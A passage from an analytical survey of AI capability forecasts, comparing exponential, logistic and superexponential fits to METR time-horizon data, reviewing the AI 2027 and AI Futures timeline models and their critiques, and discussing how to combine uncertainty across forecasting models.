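*Base* and *reasoning* are each a logistic function of a model's release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. In Ge and colleagues' fit, the base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the horizon would then level off.

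#### The theorem on products of logistic curves

Ge and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about several technologies whose effects multiply. Each follows a logistic curve, and the inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, every technology grows exponentially, so the product does too, and much faster than any one of them. The technologies then level off one by one, and the product's growth rate falls each time. With three technologies, the rate drops from three units to about two, then one, then nearly zero. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

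The theorem shows how a series of S-curves can look like steady growth for a while and then stop. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start, so the growth rate of their product can only fall. METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, which no such product can reproduce. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, but only because it adds 1 to the reasoning term before multiplying, and the theorem does not cover that case.

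#### The table of errors

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, with errors measured in minutes. The table also shows the square root of this error, which is easier to interpret, and the quantity each fit was designed to optimize.

| Curve | Fit optimizes | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 |
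| Product, logistic parts | Probability of the observed task results | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Product, flexible spline parts | Probability of the observed task results | 512 | 23 |
| Product, exponential parts | Probability of the observed task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic has by far the smallest error in the table, but it is the only curve fitted by minimizing that error, which depends mostly on the newest models. All five errors are also in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve matches the data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons and that their product models have more parameters than METR's curve.

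The table is poor evidence that logistic parts describe AI progress better than exponential ones. In the bottom row, the product with exponential parts has eight times the error of METR's curve, but it could have matched that curve almost exactly, because it becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero. Since both curves can have the same shape, the difference in error must come from how Ge and colleagues fitted them.

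#### What the authors claim

Ge and colleagues say that past data alone cannot rule out either exponential growth or a plateau. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. In their conclusion, they are less cautious and describe the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear." *Position*, the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, though they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

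### Testing the fitted ceiling

Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling of their single logistic curve, but it can be estimated, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 6, 2025. OpenAI released o3 that April, with a horizon of about 90 minutes according to *tdko's shortform*, and GPT-5 that August, with a horizon of 137 minutes. Since the curve's typical error is only about five minutes, its value at the inflection point was probably between these two figures. Doubling them gives a ceiling of about 3 to 4.6 hours.

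Later models have to be compared with this ceiling on the same set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's newer set, so a rough adjustment is to raise the ceiling by 55% as well.

| AI model | Task set | 50% horizon | Fitted ceiling on that task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4 h 49 min | 3 to 4.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 11 h 59 min | 4.7 to 7.1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | 16 h or more | 4.7 to 7.1 h |

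All three models are above the ceiling. METR published the figure for Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but Ge and colleagues did not include that model.

The first two results are not decisive, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 1 hour 49 minutes and the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes. Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, even though METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The highest of Barry's estimates for Opus 4.6 was 2.2 times the lowest, and dividing 16 hours by 2.2 gives 7.3 hours, still just above the adjusted ceiling.

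*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) also predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, using the model's results on benchmarks other than METR's, before METR had published a figure. Together, these results make a ceiling of 3 to 4.6 hours untenable.

METR's time-horizon data do not rule out a high ceiling, such as 1,000 hours. At 16 hours, a logistic curve with that ceiling is only 1.6% below the matching exponential, so the data fit both equally well.

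The product of the base and reasoning curves needs a separate test because it stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about five hours by April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos Preview's 16 hours would correspond to about ten on the old tasks, so the product model and the exponential were both too low by roughly a factor of two. Growth also didn't visibly slow around June 2026, the predicted inflection point for reasoning. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that September was almost exactly on the line for reasoning models.

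Ge and colleagues can attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough, since their explanation allows for further ones. But a forecast of leveling off would then need evidence about how often breakthroughs happen, which a curve fitted to time horizons cannot provide.

### Whether a forecast should include a ceiling

Some writers on AI forums argue that an exponential forecast is incomplete because the growth is certain to end. They want forecasters to give a ceiling and an inflection point every time, preferably with ranges, or at least to say so if they think both are too far away to matter.

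Others reply that a model can be useful without covering everything. Someone calculating the path of a baseball treats gravity as constant, although it weakens with height, because the ball never goes high enough for the difference to matter. If nobody knows where a ceiling is, adding one to the model may only make the forecast look more precise than it is.

One weakness of the comparison with baseball is that a ball falls back to the ground, where the simple model works, whereas an exponential rises quickly toward any ceiling. If the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days when far below its ceiling, the inflection point comes in February 2027 with a ceiling of 100 hours, May 2028 with 1,000 hours, and July 2029 with 10,000 hours. The ceiling therefore matters in all three cases for a forecast that runs to 2030. A forecaster can show this range of dates without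 claiming to know which ceiling is right.

#### Scott Alexander's reply

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes the appeal to S-curves. He accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that it need not end just when someone is analyzing it. His list of examples begins with the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues. It also includes official solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed installations leveling off, though they kept growing, and United Nations projections that repeatedly and wrongly showed falling birth rates declining more slowly.

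Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show which error is more common. He also describes a case where growth did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, because no government or company wanted to pay for a faster aircraft.

He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what causes it. When that is impossible, he recommends *Lindy's Law*, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The arithmetic behind it assumes that today is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life. If the trend is *T* years old, then

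chance that it ends within the next s years = s / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven more years is 50%. Seven years is therefore the median remaining time, though he calls it the average. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

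The result depends on when the trend began. Counting from 2012 instead would make it 14 years old and lower the two-year chance to 12.5%. Alexander also says the relevant age for a trend nobody understands is the time since it last changed shape. Epoch AI found breakpoints in 2024, which makes that age about two years and the chance of another change within the next two years about 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, so the 50% isn't the probability that growth levels off.

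Lindy's Law applies only when the forecaster knows nothing else, and AI forecasters know something about computing power. OpenAI's spending plans and the limit on the length of training runs both suggest that growth in compute will slow before 2030, which supports a forecast of slower exponential growth more than a forecast of a plateau. Alexander's rule is most useful as a check. Someone who is confident that AI progress will level off within two years needs evidence strong enough to raise the probability well above 22%.

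### How language models forecast growth that stops

More capable AI models can be more prone to extending a trend for too long, which is as much an error as ending it too early. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested this with 50 simulated epidemics. In each, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission, then peaked and declined. The language models received 60 time steps from the rising phase as plain numbers, with no mention of an epidemic, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead.

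For each forecast, a model gave five values, ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its forecast distribution. Merrill and colleagues scored each set of five using the *continuous ranked probability score*, which measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model's accuracy and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

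| Data | Number of AI models | Correlation of capability with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 27 | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear growth with a similar drop | 30 | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |

More capable models did worse on the epidemics and better on the linear series. Both kinds of series dropped suddenly, so the drop alone cannot explain the result. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised their upper estimates far above what happened but hardly changed their lower estimates.

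The design penalizes this error heavily. Every simulated epidemic ended in a decline that no one could have predicted from the data, so a model that correctly identified the growth was bound to score badly. The score also measures errors in the units of the series, so if the outcome is 10, it penalizes a forecast of 1,000 far more than a forecast of 0.1, although each is wrong by a factor of 100.

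#### Results on real data

The pattern also appeared in real data, again without labels. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for American house prices before the crash and −0.59 for episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because growth was known to have stopped, so the results cannot show how often models would fail in everyday use.

The measles test avoids that problem. It covers 1,339 seasonal outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, which were not selected for severity. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). This reversal did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks grow less explosively.

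Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without additional training to follow instructions. Both the larger size and the additional training increased the errors on epidemics that stopped abruptly, and the two effects compounded.

The scoring method can hide all of this. When Merrill and colleagues asked only whether a value would exceed a single threshold, more capable models scored better, even when the answers came from the same forecasts. On such a question, a forecast slightly above the threshold scores the same as one a million times above it. Someone choosing a language model to forecast growth should therefore test its whole range of estimates.

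Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the starting date for the COVID-19 data, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, this made no difference, although models correctly named the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

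## Growth that speeds itself up

An exponential forecast can also err in the other direction, putting every milestone too late if the growth rate keeps rising. AI forecasters describe two routes to such superexponential growth. One is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The other is a claim about tasks, that each further doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. This second route could produce superexponential growth even if AI never helped researchers.

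### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, with *r* below 1. The first *n* doublings then take

d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1) = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As *n* increases, r^n shrinks toward zero. Even infinitely many doublings therefore end after a finite time:

T = d / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter, *T* is 4/0.1, or 40 months. Solving the first equation for *n* gives the whole path:

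horizon after t months = starting horizon × (1 − t/T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / ln(1/r)

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at month *T*. The next table shows how much *r* matters when the first doubling takes 4 months.

| r | Growth in the first year | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 12.8-fold | 21 months | 27 months |
| 0.90 | 10.5-fold | 26 months | 40 months |
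| 0.95 | 9.0-fold | 32 months | 80 months |
| 1 (exponential) | 8-fold | 40 months | Never |

One of these paths ends in 27 months and another never ends, but after a year the fastest is only 1.6 times as high as the slowest. METR's intervals for single AI models are wider than that, so a forecaster could hardly tell the paths apart with a year of data.

### Why one data point can move the date

The end date depends on 1 − *r*, so it becomes more sensitive to errors in *r* as *r* approaches 1. An error of 0.01 in *r* moves the date by about four months at *r* = 0.9 and by more than a year at *r* = 0.95.

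Suppose three AI models with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours are released at months 0, 4 and 7.6. The first doubling took 4 months and the second took 3.6, so *r* is 0.9 and the curve reaches infinity at month 40. If the third horizon had been 10% higher, at 4.4 hours, the curve through the three points would have an *r* of 0.80 and would reach infinity at month 20. If it had been 10% lower, *r* would be above 1 and the curve would never reach infinity.

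More data points reduce the effect but don't remove it, because the newest and least certain points still provide most of the evidence on whether growth is speeding up. Epoch AI also could not single out one accelerating curve in its comparison.

### How feedback produces the same formula

The compute-limited model of Whitfill and colleagues excludes feedback because experiments are its only input. To include it, let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that a 1% rise in *S* raises the total research effort by *m*%, because better AI does better research. With compute held fixed,

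dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) · S^m

As before, β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. Dividing by *S* gives a growth rate proportional to S^(m−β). Growth speeds up if *m* is larger than β, that is, if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

For research effort to double, *S* must rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). The time each doubling of effort takes therefore changes by the ratio

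r = 2^(β/m − 1)

Feedback thus leads to the same shrinking doubling times as before, except that *r* now comes from the returns to research. AI could give research a single boost or a growing one, and Davidson and Houlden estimate these effects separately in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They expect AI that automates AI research to initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The returns to research then determine whether progress accelerates further or slows down. An eightfold boost would cut a four-month doubling time to two weeks, but growth would still be exponential if *r* were 1.

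### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. The group also published a forecast of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon, in four steps:

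1. The forecast starts in early 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.
2. The forecasters choose a shape. They gave 40–45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time, 45–50% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth.
3. They choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster chose a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.
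4. They shorten the resulting wait to allow for AI's help with research, which increases as AI improves.

The parameter *r* enters in the second step and makes the third much less important. Without the research boost, the horizon would grow exponentially, reaching a month and a half of work after 45 months and ten years of work after 73. With *r* = 0.9, it would reach them after 29 and 37 months. Two forecasters who disagree 80-fold about the horizon required would therefore differ by only eight months, rather than 28.

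With all parameters at their medians, the full calculation gave January 2027 assuming superexponential growth and September 2028 assuming exponential growth. Even the exponential version accelerated in calendar time, because the fourth step still applied.

### A physicist's criticism and the authors' reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist published a long criticism of this forecast after reviewing its code. Lifland and his colleagues replied briefly at first and in detail late that year. They paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes but rejected the overall conclusion that the model was bad.

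The critic found little support for a growth curve that goes to infinity, and none for setting *r* to exactly 0.9, as the original code did, with no uncertainty. One of the published arguments supported the opposite conclusion. The forecasters took it as a sign of acceleration that companies were releasing AI models sooner after training them. But if the delay used to be longer, the earlier models existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so the true growth was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument, and a revised version added uncertainty about *r*. In their detailed reply, the forecasters admitted that their thinking on the curve's shape had been underdeveloped, but said they should have given superexponential growth more weight.

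The formula T = d/(1 − r) does not include the starting horizon, so the horizon would become infinite on the same date even if today's AI could handle only tasks of a few nanoseconds. The critic considered this absurd. The forecasters replied that a lower starting horizon should have a longer first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on the level already reached. With *r* = 0.9, halving the starting horizon would lengthen the first doubling from 4 months to 4.4 and move the date of an infinite horizon from month 40 to month 44. This answers the objection in principle, but the code did not make the adjustment automatically, so anyone who changed only the starting horizon got a misleading result.

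When run backward, the code implied that AI progress in 2022 had been slower than it would have been without any AI help. The forecasters traced this to a bug. AI's boost to research was supposed to rise from 1.1 times the normal speed to 8.5 times. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The forecasters had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better, though the forecasters acknowledged this was partly luck, since they had not tested the fit before publication.

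The second method began with a logistic curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters had guessed the curve's ceiling. When the critic estimated the ceiling from the data instead, AI's scores were already close to it. The simulation did not use the fitted curve's dates, only the forecasters' own estimates. The forecasters replied that adjusting a fit by judgment is legitimate, but they agreed that they had not explained this clearly and left RE-Bench out of their next model.

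A widely shared chart compared new AI models with a curve labeled as the scenario's path, and two of the authors cited the match as weak evidence for their forecast. But the forecasting model had not produced that curve. The authors apologized, and later found that the curve also contained a bug. They argued that a typical path from the real model rose more slowly in 2025, so the new data would have looked even better next to it.

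The critic fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past. They defended their model's extra parameters, arguing that a forecaster would otherwise have to account for the same factors by intuition, which nobody could inspect.

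Correcting the problems found by this critic and another, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters call such revisions normal for a young field and note that 2027 remained plausible. That is fair, but a shift of more than two years also shows that a simulated range of dates reveals little about errors in the simulation itself.

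### The AI Futures Model

The group's next attempt was the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). Its first milestone is an "automated coder," an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In this model, successive doublings of the horizon require shrinking increases in effective compute, the product of training compute and software quality, rather than directly taking less time. On a logarithmic scale, each increase is *r* times as large as the one before. Lifland's median for *r* is 0.92.

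The calculation first finds how much effective compute an automated coder would need. It then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, including the feedback from AI that writes code and helps choose experiments. If compute grows more slowly, the predicted date is later.

The new version put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old superexponential forecast. The forecasters attribute about two of those years to a smaller boost from AI before it can fully automate coding, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new parameter estimates. The AI Futures Project says improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did.

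#### How far the date depends on r

A forum user reported that setting *r* to 1, which makes growth plain exponential, delays the model's forecast for the automated coder to 2042. This result holds only for one set of assumptions. The next table compares it with other runs of the same model.

| Other assumptions | Growth of the horizon | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | Superexponential | 2029 |
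| Kokotajlo's | Exponential | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, but with a doubling time of about 4 months | Exponential | 2030 |
| Website's starting values | Almost exponential (r = 0.99) | January 2040 |
| Website's starting values | Exponential | 2042 |

Assuming exponential growth therefore delays the forecast date by five years under Kokotajlo's assumptions and by about a decade under the website's. A shorter current doubling time can cancel most of the delay.

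METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that this sensitivity, which can move the date from 2028 to 2049, is excessive, and offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine *r*, and would rather rely on direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research. One of the AI Futures forecasters doubts that such measurements are much more precise. Even so, if they show that AI barely helped researchers before 2025 and helped them substantially a year later, automation is rising steeply, which is evidence against a date as late as 2049.

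#### The case for easier doublings

The forecasters' main argument is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in finite time. The conclusion depends on what the horizon measures. An infinite value makes sense if the horizon measures how AI compares with people, but it may not if the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, because there may always be harder ones.

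Even with the first definition, the argument shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The time horizon could grow exponentially for years and then jump, so the argument doesn't determine the current value of *r*. The forecasters acknowledge that a late jump is conceivable but think gradual acceleration is more likely.

Their second argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, while very long projects mostly take planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Long projects use these skills repeatedly, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Lifland expects this to matter substantially only for tasks lasting weeks or months. But the formula applies the same *r* from the first doubling, and he acknowledges that this makes it too aggressive at short horizons.

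The measured range provides little support for either argument. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve was nearly straight above 30 minutes and ended at 30 hours, below the range where Lifland expects the change.

A reader of the new model raised the more basic objection that both arguments describe how ability translates into a time horizon, and do not show that ability itself will grow faster. If long horizons require less ability than expected, AI will reach a one-year horizon sooner, but the ability needed to replace a coding staff may then correspond to a longer horizon. The forecasters answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do the job. Their answer works only if the required horizon, which they set by judgment, is right.

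### How strong the feedback is so far

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contribution to research. METR's time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, before AI coding tools were good enough to explain the change. Kokotajlo attributes it mainly to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Companies cannot keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back toward its long-run average. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that AI made software research only 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

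METR found that AI's own contribution explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests a much stronger effect by October 2026. If the finding is right, the feedback has become important within a year. But a single increase in speed does not determine *r*, because growth could then continue exponentially at the faster rate. Doubling times keep shrinking only if the boost itself keeps growing, and it would take several such measurements to establish that.

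The AI Futures Model does not assume that each doubling of research speed will be shorter than the last. In its median case, once AI has automated all AI research, β/m is about 1.27 if better choices of experiments are the only source of further progress. Each doubling then takes 2^0.27, or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. The ratio is below 1, which makes each doubling shorter than the last, in 38% of simulations. The earlier *AI 2027* forecast had assumed a ratio of about 0.7, at which even an endless series of doublings would finish in little more than three times the length of the first.

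#### When doublings cannot get any shorter

Feedback also takes time, because researchers have to run experiments and train new AI models before they can benefit from an improvement. The physicist used this point to challenge the last part of the *AI 2027* curve, where the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Companies could hardly gather much more data, build more data centers or train a new model in that time, so it is unclear what would cause the improvement.

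A minimum doubling time keeps the forecast finite. With a first doubling of 4 months and *r* = 0.9, the first 14 doublings take 31 months, and the next one would take less than a month. The formula fits infinitely many more doublings into the following nine months. If no doubling can take less than a month, the horizon grows only about 570-fold in those nine months and continues to grow exponentially afterward.

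Computing power can impose a similar limit. The AI Futures Project expects further automation of coding to matter less as experiments become the bottleneck. A fast AI programmer can prepare an experiment in minutes, but running it may occupy thousands of chips for days. Better judgment about which experiments to run would help more, which is why the group's fastest scenarios depend on it.

### AI 2027 compared with what happened

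By December 2025, the forecasters had concluded that 80% time horizons were growing more slowly than their median parameters for *AI 2027* implied. They now forecast the superhuman coder five years later than before, and the slower growth accounted for 0.6 years of that change. Kokotajlo still expected events to follow roughly the scenario's sequence, perhaps a year or two later.

Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, 14 months after the AI model used to set the forecast's 15-minute starting point. The next table compares Mythos Preview's 80% horizon with three extrapolations that leave out any boost from AI research.

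| Extrapolation from 15 minutes | 80% horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 207 days | 62 minutes |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 130 minutes |
| First doubling 4.5 months, r = 0.9 | 174 minutes |
| METR's measurement of Mythos Preview | 186 minutes |

The superexponential curve is closest to Mythos Preview's result, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. If the 55% adjustment for GPT-5 also applies to Mythos Preview, its result corresponds to about 120 minutes on the old tasks, which is closer to the exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The comparison supports the fast starting rate in *AI 2027* over METR's original trend, but it cannot show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. The scenario's superhuman coder is due in March 2027.

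## How models that agree on the past diverge, and how to combine them

Growth curves that agree on the past can reach the same milestone years apart, and some may never reach it. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with four growth curves fitted to METR's task results. The four curves describe the past almost equally well.

### A reanalysis of METR's data

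METR fits a success curve to each AI system and then a trend line to the resulting horizons. The reanalysis does both at once with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. Like the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimates ability and difficulty together:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

difficulty = constant + slope × log(human time) + the task's own deviation

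ability = growth curve(release date) + the AI system's own deviation

Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong AI systems from weak ones. As in Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because the model estimates everything together, its forecast includes uncertainty about the tasks.

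The author tried linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves for the growth of ability. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so linear growth in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve is S-shaped. The next table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from discussions of the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

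| Curve for ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

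The newest AI system in the data is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the gaps between the forecast dates are now more useful than the dates themselves. The linear and quadratic curves reach the lower threshold 10 months apart and the higher one 31 months apart.

The four curves predict past results almost equally well. Their leave-one-out predictive scores differ by at most about 6 points. Each score is the sum of the log probabilities that a curve's model gave to each result when that result was left out of the fitting. All four have a Brier score of 0.067 (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), while always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

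These near-ties are weaker evidence about the growth curves than they seem. Such a score normally leaves out a single result but keeps the AI system's other results in the data. The joint model lets each system deviate from the curve, so those other results largely determine the system's estimated ability, whatever the curve's shape. Leaving out all results from the newest systems would be a harder test and closer to forecasting.

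The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date stayed where the prior assumptions had put it, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

#### The older data

The main analysis uses only AI systems from METR's newer dataset. A METR researcher commented that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points, so adding the older results did not show which curve was best. The older results also showed a bend shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

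Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The break fell in early 2024, close to the one Epoch AI found in its capability index, and the second line was nearly eight times as steep as the first. A method for weighting models gave 64% of the weight to the broken line and 36% to a single straight line, but Korenblit notes that the two fit almost equally well and says the result only leans toward the broken line.

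#### The dispute over 80% horizons

The post also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, but this claim is much less secure. It depends on the difference between what the author calls a typical task, which is of average difficulty for its length, and a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length, which gives the marginal success rate. At 80% success, unusually hard tasks lower the marginal horizon more than unusually easy ones raise it.

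The METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because its fit includes every task of a given length. The author withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical version. For the newest AI system in the original post, METR had reported 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes by one definition and 5 by the other. Barry, who had built a similar Bayesian model, agreed that the marginal definition is right but got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He guesses that the post counts errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also suggests raising the 80% horizons, by perhaps 20%.

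Even a tenfold error would affect distant dates less than the choice of curve. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months under the linear curve and 10 under the quadratic. Switching from the linear to the quadratic curve brings that date forward by 34 months under the typical definition and 44 under the marginal one.

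### Four paths from the same starting point

A simple illustration shows how quickly such differences grow. It is not a forecast. Suppose that the time horizon is 12 hours today and follows one of four paths for 24 months:

- It levels off along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 24 hours.
- It doubles every 7 months.
- It doubles every 4 months.
- It doubles in 4 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

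| Path | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 24 hours | 18 hours | 21 hours | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 22 hours | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 34 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| Shrinking doublings | 35 hours | 125 hours | about 5,000 hours |

After six months, the fastest path is only twice as high as the slowest, which is within the usual error of a single METR measurement. After two years it is more than 200 times as high.

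The equal-weight mean of the four values at 24 months is about 1,480 hours. Three of the four paths are below it, and the fastest path contributes 84% of the total. If each doubling on that path took 12% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the path would reach about 11,900 hours and the mean would more than double, to about 3,200. That difference would be hard to detect in a year of data.

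The *median*, which with four values is the average of the middle two, stays at 449 hours. The *geometric mean*, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back into hours, rises from about 330 to 410, so it is less sensitive than the ordinary mean. At month 40 the fastest path reaches infinity and both means become infinite, while the median is about 6,500 hours.

If the four paths are equally likely, their ordinary mean is the expected number of hours. But it is a poor guide to which horizon is likely, and it depends most on the path whose parameters are hardest to estimate.

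### How much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of path

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give a formula that separates two sources of uncertainty in a combined forecast. It applies when the forecaster treats each model as a possible description of the future:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their means

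σ² = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

Here wₖ is the weight of model *k*, μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance of its forecast, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The variance within the models comes from parameter uncertainty and noise, and the variance between them comes from uncertainty about which model to use.

For the illustration, the natural unit is the doubling, or the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. METR (2026) describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent AI systems. Suppose that today's 12 hours has an error of that size, and that the number of future doublings on each path is uncertain by 20% either way, which matches METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023. If both are independent 95% ranges, the variances in squared doublings are:

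| Months ahead | Average variance within paths | Variance between paths | Share between paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 39% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 76% |
| 24 | 0.57 | 8.28 | 94% |

At six months, most of the uncertainty is within the paths, and a better measurement of today's horizon would reduce it. At 24 months, even a perfect measurement would lower the total variance only from 8.8 to 8.6.

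The variance between paths also depends on which paths the forecaster included. With only the two exponentials, it would be 1.7 at 24 months instead of 8.3. A forecaster who leaves out a plausible path gets a narrower range without any new evidence, so the variance is not a measurement of the world in the way an error bar on a test result is.

The reanalysis of METR's data also shows model choice accounting for a growing share of the uncertainty, measured here in dates instead of doublings. When the 95% intervals of the three curves that reach the thresholds are converted into variances, differences between the curves account for 47% of the total variance at the one-month threshold and 62% at the 125-year threshold. The saturating curve would add to these differences, but it almost never reaches the thresholds, so it has no usable date.

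Epidemic models can differ just as much. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the variation between models was similar to or greater than the variation within any one model. Single models tended to capture less than half the spread of the combined projection, so a decision-maker who consulted only one would usually have been too confident.

### Averaging hours, logarithms or dates

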